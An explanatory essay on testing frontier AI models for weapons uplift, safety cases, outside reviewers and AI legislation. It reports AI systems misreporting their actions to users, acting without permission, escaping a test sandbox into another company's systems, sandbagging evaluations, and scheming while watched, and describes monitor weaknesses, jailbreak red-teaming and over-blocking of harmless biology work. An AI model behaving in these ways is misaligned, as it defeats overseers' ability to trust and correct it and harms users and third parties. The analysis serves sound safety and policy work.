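A low score is evidence of safety only if the testers got the most help the model could give. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although asking about a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious use of the model. Some participants hardly used the models at all. But those who used them more did no better at the one task where the researchers could check, so it isn't clear that more use would have helped, though more skilled use might have.

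Elicitation also matters in tests without human participants. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the knowledge it had failed to use. An attacker might provide that hint by accident, or build a tool that provides it every time. In its post, METR points out that outsiders can take months to develop the tools that make a model most useful, long after the developer has decided to release it.

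A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. A dishonest developer could use the same method to get a model approved.

Crude sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, can produce a score well below chance. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 50 correct answers, and a score of 20 would be almost impossible by chance. A model that scored 20 must have recognised many of the right answers in order to avoid them. But a model that aimed for 50 would look as if it didn't know the answers. To check for this, testers can retrain a copy on correct answers. If its score rises sharply after very little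 training, the knowledge was probably there all along. If it does not, the model may lack the knowledge, or this particular training may have failed to bring it out.

A model could sandbag of its own accord only if it recognised that it was being tested, and models increasingly write that they suspect this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models wrote this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. Counting such remarks gives only a partial measure, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. None of this shows that the models hid any knowledge of biology, but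 it does mean that a poor score from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence than the same score would have been a few years ago.

### How developers have decided without proof

Developers have had to decide whether to release models with evidence of this quality. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, the company had run planning trials, expert red-teaming and a range of biology tests, and could not rule out that the model would give the kind of uplift that level was designed to guard against.

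In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software. It treated the product as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. Google also increased its precautions that year.

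These companies applied the burden of proof much as Bengio and colleagues had recommended, by assuming the model was dangerous when the evidence was inconclusive. They released it anyway, with filters and monitoring, so the argument is again about whether the safeguards work.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore no longer argues that its strongest models are unable to help with existing weapons, only that they are unable to help with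 novel ones.

The evidence on novel weapons comes largely from exercises with experts, because beginners are unlikely to invent a new pathogen. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported an exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new.

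Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but asked what number would have changed the answer. If nobody states in advance which result would cross the threshold, the company can decide that each modest increase is still not enough. The participants' opinions about what they could have done alone are also weaker evidence than a comparison group. The company can also move the threshold, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report records an update to the one for novel weapons.

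When a developer assumes the worst about how much a model could help with weapons, it also blocks harmless work, mostly by biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because it had been stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block subjects such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. Better evidence that a model gives little help with weapons would let a developer justify answering more of these questions.

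### Training a model without the knowledge

Developers could avoid much of this guesswork if the model had never learned anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Before training, they removed documents about dangerous biology with an automatic filter that searched for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which matches to drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

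The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models with safeguards added after their original training.

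The protection is incomplete because the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt. A model connected to a search engine may therefore find what its developer removed. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology or learn them from less text. As with any harm judge, somebody also has to decide which documents count as dangerous.

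O'Brien and colleagues' tests showed that certain attempts to restore the knowledge failed up to a certain budget. That is useful to know about open weights, and a regulator could specify the budget. But the tests do not show that every attempt would fail, or that a person using the model would gain nothing.

### Retraining a model to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI took a more direct approach before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Acting as a well-funded attacker would, they removed the refusals from gpt-oss, trained it to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats, and let it browse the web. They ran a similar test for cyberattacks.

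The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level. The retrained model was only slightly better at biology than the best open-weight models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

When a release cannot be reversed, this test is much better than counting refusals. But it shows only the worst that one team managed in a limited time. Attackers will have years, with better training methods and tools, and could combine the model with others that do not exist yet. The comparison with o3 also relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was not too dangerous, which was based on the kinds of tests described above. Wallace and colleagues tested the model itself and did not test people using it in a laboratory.

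Comparing a model with other open models raises a different problem, because uplift depends on what is already public and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in a row each publish a model that makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, the attacker's chances are multiplied by about 2.6, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

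## Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's written explanation of why its evidence, such as test scores, red-teaming and a trial with beginners, justifies releasing a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which limits the argument to "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot therefore doesn't cover the same model once it can search the web or anyone can download it.

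### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts from one top claim, such as "this chatbot adds fewer than 100 deaths a year to the expected toll of biological attacks". The writer divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and keeps dividing those until evidence can support each one directly.

Reviewers then look for reasons a step might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. The evidence may be weak, for example because the red-teamers didn't try very hard. Or the smaller claims may all be true but the top claim false, because the writer overlooked a way the harm could happen.

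Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Britain extended them to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, and to the railways in 1994. The operator had to argue that its system was safe, and a regulator had to accept the argument. In these industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and revise it until the system goes out of service.

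### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds. The developer could argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to (inability), that other measures, such as filters and monitoring, would stop the harm even though the model is capable of it (control), or that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm (trustworthiness). The fourth kind, deference, is for much more powerful AI and relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

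The Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote a template for making the inability argument about cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer lists ways the model could contribute to serious harm, then chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of each one. It then decides how to run the tests, including what tools to give the model, and connects the results to the top claim. For instance, if the worry were that an unskilled criminal might use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, a stand-in task might be to break into a practice network. A reviewer could then ask whether the practice network was harder to break into than a real hospital's, or whether the criminal could succeed by a method that nobody had listed.

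*Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a similar argument in which the developer shows that the model stays below a series of red lines for dangerous capabilities. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sound.

The inability argument is becoming harder to make for biological weapons, because the leading companies now treat their strongest models as possibly able to help with known threats. These companies need a control argument instead.

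### A safety case for a chatbot's safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a complete control argument for a hypothetical developer whose model would help people cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards, the model adds less than a threshold T to the harm expected each year.

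The safety case covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The safeguards are refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, identity checks and bans. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and its filters against new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the answers obtained against the time spent getting around the safeguards.

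These curves must be adjusted before they apply to novices. Red-teamers would spend most of their time opening new accounts if the developer actually banned them, so in the example they keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty whenever they would have lost one. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks.

A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could finish all the requests in an afternoon, before the next daily retraining, whereas a novice can use only a few answers a day because the rest of the work takes so long. During the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three successful requests as well as every 24 hours.

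### From time spent to harm expected

Time matters in this model because attackers run out of patience. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt, and how likely an attempt of each length is to succeed. The expected harm per year is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average harm from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates R with and without the model, and the difference is the uplift.

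The red-team results change p(t). A novice who needs answers to r requests, at Q requests a day, would take r/Q days with an unrestricted model. With safeguards, the same progress also takes E(r) days of jailbreaking:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

The paper's curves have no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the red team finds that each day's worth of useful answers takes three days of jailbreaking. A novice would then get as far in four months with the safeguarded model, three of them spent jailbreaking, as in one month with the unrestricted model.

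| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts per year | Chance of success with no model | Chance with the unrestricted model | Chance with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 4 months | 15 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 16 months | 5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.065 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

If each success kills 1,000 people on average, the unrestricted model adds about 895 deaths a year and the safeguarded model adds 65. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the developer can release the model with its safeguards but not without them.

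The red team measured only one input, how much effort jailbreaking takes. Everything else in the table is an estimate of what strangers would do, partly informed by tests of the model's abilities. With 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the safeguarded model would add 130 deaths and fail. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can adjust them to err on the side of caution.

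The risk model unrealistically assumes that novices make the same requests to the chatbot however much time the safeguards add. If every useful day took 15 days of jailbreaking, 16 months of effort would be worth only one month with the unrestricted chatbot, and the formula would give a 0.2% chance of success. The same person had a 1% chance without the chatbot, so the formula implies that the chatbot saves lives by wasting attackers' time. A sensible attacker would simply stop using it, so the developer should use the higher of the two chances.

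### Keeping the argument true after release

A safety case can become false in a day if somebody posts a universal jailbreak. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working after release, gives it money to buy jailbreaks on the black market, and recalculates the risk as new results come in. If the estimated risk is rising toward the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

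Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is soon enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once. Novices would still need months to use the answers, so the risk doesn't jump immediately. In the simulation, it takes three months to cross the threshold, leaving the developer two months to spare.

The margin depends on the paper's chosen parameters and on its assumption that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely known. The paper also concedes that the method fails for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days. Biological weapons are one of the better cases for it because the laboratory work is so slow. The plan works only for a hosted service, not for open weights.

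The full case rests on ten claims that need evidence of their own. The table lists four of them, with doubts a reviewer might raise.

| Claim | Evidence in the example | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | Attackers find a route the experts did not think of |
| The red-teamers are better at jailbreaking than novices | The developer hires them for skill, pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company | A more skilled outsider publishes a jailbreak that the red team missed |
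| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | In 2025, models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably | Newer models recognise tests more often |
| The safeguards stay in place | Company policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Someone steals the weights, or the company loosens the filters to please customers |

### How confident anyone can be in the whole argument

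A developer can multiply the probabilities of the individual claims in a safety case only if the claims are independent. With ten independent claims at 95% each, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the claims are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. To guarantee 99% for the whole case whether or not the claims are independent, the developer would need 99.9% for each of the ten.

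Even 99% would be too low for the strictest limits. Suppose the case argues that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and that the chance would be 1 in 100 if the argument turned out to be wrong. The overall chance is then:

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1.1 in 10,000

That is 11 times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument, so a better score on any one test would hardly change the result.

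This arithmetic is too harsh in one way, because a claim can be slightly wrong without invalidating the case, particularly if the developer has left a margin. A more basic problem is that nobody measured the 95%. Red-teaming gives a count, but a judgement such as "experts consider this assumption conservative" does not, and six of the ten claims in Clymer and colleagues' example rest wholly or partly on expert judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that engineers in older industries do assess their confidence in a safety case. For a chatbot, confidence estimates are probably most useful for showing the developer which claim is weakest and needs more work.

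People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who has the same worry about AI companies and thinks that writing a safety case would get researchers into the habit of arguing that a model is safe.

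Developers could reduce this bias by assigning someone to argue against the case and publishing the objections with it. A safety case at least shows critics which step to dispute. When a company publishes only a long list of test results, readers have to guess how those results led to the decision.

### Greenblatt's objection

In 2025 Greenblatt predicted that companies probably won't produce high-assurance safety cases if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives soon. He used "high-assurance safety case" to mean an argument, open to outside audit, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very small. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing one before they deployed such a system.

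To make a safety case, a company would have to protect its model from hackers working for the most capable states, which Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage within four years. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides other goals by behaving well while people are watching. An honest model and a scheming one would give the same good answers in an ordinary test, so more such tests would not show which kind the company had. Greenblatt also doubted that, without outside pressure, companies would pause while they looked for better evidence.

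Supporters of requiring safety cases usually reply that the requirement is meant to put pressure on companies. If every company had to show that its risks were acceptably low, they would all spend more on safety research, and careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage to careless ones. This is a good argument for a legal requirement, but it doesn't give companies a way to rule out scheming.

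A developer can also make a more modest safety case. Clymer and colleagues' example concerns novices and a model that cannot cause large-scale harm on its own, so it mostly avoids the problem of scheming. Greenblatt accepts that cases with a lower standard might influence companies, but he expects fairly small effects, especially at the less responsible ones. Others quoted in the same post think safety cases will be useful anyway, because they give researchers, engineers and policymakers a common document to work on.

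### What companies produced in 2026

The documents companies published in 2026 contain many parts of a safety case, but they are less demanding than the safety cases Greenblatt had in mind.

Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports describe threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions. They also cover risks that would exist even if Anthropic released nothing, because its competitors' models pose them too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the policy as a statement of plans, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic says it will work towards having outsiders review the reports in public. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the methodology of one report while agreeing that the risk was low. A regulator who asked only for a report's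 conclusion would not learn about problems with the argument behind it.

OpenAI's interest in safety cases followed an accident. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until it had, among other things, "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August. (Alignment means that a model does what people intend.)

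On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the risks of such training before it begins. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. The guidelines call for evidence on how the developer trained, contained and monitored the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi adds that they provide for written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks following all of them would be a great improvement but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

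The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the decision to release a model. Training needs its own argument because the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each step from research to use by its own staff and then by the public. The named reviewers are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

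### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

That September, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. The company had planned to launch the model in October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. The tests found that the new model was better at persisting with difficult tasks but worse in other respects. It went ahead without permission more often, sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

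The improvement and the faults may be connected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to train an agent both to push through obstacles and to stop at limits set by its user. OpenAI plans to keep working with the same underlying model.

The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that they would stop a model customers wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as fairly routine and said the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons not to release it. The faults also concerned the model's own conduct, and the reports of the decision do not mention help with weapons. OpenAI built and tested the model, set the standard for release and decided that the model had not met it. If OpenAI had decided to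 release the model, outsiders would have had no safety case to examine.

### Reviewers who need the developer's permission

Outside reviewers are supposed to solve this problem, but they depend on the developer for access. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It does receive access to models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A reviewer in that position has no financial reason to please a company, but may still worry that the company won't invite it back.

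The terms on which outside reviewers get access vary widely. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. A safety case that relied on that monitoring would have contained a false claim. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

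METR got better terms at Anthropic in October. Six of its staff received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for things like customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In a separate METR study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, though, Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish.

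In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards, partly to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims could serve as the sub-claims of a safety case about scheming.

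OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, another of the groups, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its discoveries.

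A regulator could make reviewers much less dependent on the developer by choosing them itself and requiring the developer to give them access. The reviewers would still need the developer's help to navigate its systems.

### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

Even good reviewers' results apply only to the model they tested. The developer might change it afterwards without any dishonest intent, because companies fix faults, compress models to make them cheaper to run and adjust their filters. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example makes such changes every day, so its safety case has to include a claim that the safeguards in the test were no stronger than the ones customers get.

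The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash of the weights as a short fingerprint. Changing even one number among a trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, and forging a match is practically impossible. A reviewer records the fingerprint of the tested weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and compare fingerprints.

Customers of a hosted service never see the model file, so the computer that runs it has to supply evidence that it is the approved model. In a method called remote attestation, a chip holds a secret key that its manufacturer installed. The reviewer sends the chip a random number. The chip combines this number with a fingerprint of the loaded software and weights, then signs the result with its key. The reviewer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. Because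 the random number is new each time, the developer cannot reuse an old answer.

This shows what one machine has loaded, but a large service uses thousands. A developer could keep the approved model on some machines and send most customers to machines running a different one. To prevent this, each answer would need its own signature, and reviewers could check the signatures on random answers through ordinary accounts. If 1% of answers came from an unapproved model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But if the developer can recognise the reviewers' accounts, it can send their requests only to machines running the approved model.

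What the fingerprint covers also matters, because the same weights can behave quite differently with a different filter, new standing instructions or access to the web. If the fingerprint leaves out the filters, the developer can switch them off without changing it. If it includes them, it changes with every update, and the reviewer's earlier approval does not cover the updated system. The reviewer could instead approve the updating procedure and repeat some of the tests after each change, but would then be relying on the procedure rather than on a test of the exact system in use.

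People also have to trust the chip and the company that made it. Researchers have extracted secret keys from such chips, and the developer keeps the machines in its own building, where the hardware is easiest to attack.

A reviewer without special chips can send the same prompts to the tested copy and the public service and compare the answers. This would reveal a large change, such as a missing filter, but could easily miss a rare one. If the developer had hidden a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe before the tests began, the fingerprints of the tested and public versions would still match, because the reviewer would have approved a model that already contained the backdoor.

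## What laws and bills ask developers to show

Outside reviewers can criticise a safety case, but nobody has the power to reject one unless a law grants it. Rules that governments have adopted or considered since 2024 require developers to do at least one of five things: publish a plan for managing severe risks, test the model and report the results, let outsiders check the work, keep the risk below some standard, or get permission before release.

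Only a rule that requires permission before release blocks a model simply because the developer's evidence falls short. Under a rule that forbids "unreasonable risk", the developer usually judges its own model first, and a government that disagrees has to prove that the risk is unreasonable.

### How the American states settled on published plans

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's first version let a developer avoid most of its duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model would have no hazardous capability. Developers who could not certify this had to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against mass harm.

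That August, legislators changed the standard to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in American negligence law. Reasonable assurance is about how confident the developer can be in the result, while reasonable care is about how the developer behaves. Some courts use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which it is careless to leave out a precaution if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm it would remove, and L is the size of the loss. If a filter costs $10 million and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion, the expected saving is $100 million, so the developer should install it. If the filter costs $1 billion, the developer can leave it out and still have taken reasonable care. The remaining risk would be ten times the limit that *Affirmative safety* gave as an example.

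The final bill still barred the release of models that carried an unreasonable risk of mass harm. It also required yearly outside audits and a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, so a company could publish a very lax threshold and still comply.

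New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. An early print from the New York State Senate barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The print also came close to defining uplift in law, because it held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The attorney general could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

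The attorney general would have had to persuade the court that the risk was unreasonable. That would have been very hard with evidence as inconclusive as the results of the 2025 laboratory trial.

The legislature kept the bar on deployment when it passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that removed the bar and brought the act close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of these laws, the early version also required a yearly independent audit, which met fierce opposition and is not in the signed text. In 2026, Illinois went further with SB 315, which has the same light structure as the other state laws but requires outside evaluation.

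CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that required roughly what companies already did became law. This shows what legislatures were willing to pass, but not whether published plans are enough.

### Europe's duty to justify the risk

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs must decide in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, usually by defining tiers of capability, and must add a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

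By the time it releases a model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation untrue. This comes closest to requiring a safety case of any rule now in force. However, the company chooses and applies its own criteria, and it can release the model without waiting for an answer. The European Commission can later ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model and can fine it for refusing.

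CSIS points out that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Those harms include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which would be even harder to write a specification for than weapons.

### From "proven safe" to a voluntary order

On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models once they had been "proven safe". The White House was then considering a vetting system for models like Anthropic's Mythos, Bloomberg Law reported. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April because the model could find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems.

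Later that month President Trump cancelled an order with stricter requirements, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. He signed a narrower one on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had argued for a voluntary framework and a shorter testing period. Under the signed order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

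Less than a month after Hassett's remark, the administration had disclaimed the kind of approval he described. The order is also narrower in subject. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a classified test of cyber abilities will identify the models the framework covers. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

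Ten days later the government nevertheless used export controls to block anyone who was not a US citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CNA reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that month. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology and don't require its maker to show that it is safe.

### The FRONTIER Act

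Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and gives bigger companies heavier duties (*Section-by-Section Summary*, Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
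|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; have an outsider audit compliance every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed verifier assess continuously whether the safeguards are good enough |

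The verifier needs a standard for judging whether safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

This standard could allow a lot of risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the model passes easily, even though 1% is 1,000 times the limit in *Affirmative safety*. The standard also permits more danger from more valuable models, and the people harmed by an attack may not be the customers who benefit.

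The bill deals more carefully with the problem that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if the public can get it from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't exclude information because another company's chatbot provides it. But for weapons, the definition covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available. Congress would do well to clarify whether such help counts as public.

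The bill does not specify what evidence proves that safeguards are acceptable. Each organisation applying for a verifier's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and a new under secretary of commerce decides whether they are adequate. One verifier might ask for a large trial with beginners, while another might accept a written test. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved later falls short, which should discourage leniency. But people harmed by the model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

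A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The verifier cannot stop a release itself, but the secretary can then suspend the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, after which the secretary can renew it with a new finding.

If the company asks for a hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The burden of proof is therefore on the government, but it is fairly light because the secretary can act first and justify the order afterwards. A court can overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary.

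However, the emergency power requires a finding of imminent danger, so weak evidence that a model is safe is not enough to invoke it. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the related criticism that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. An order would also do little about published weights, because it binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the model.

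### Rival proposals in Congress

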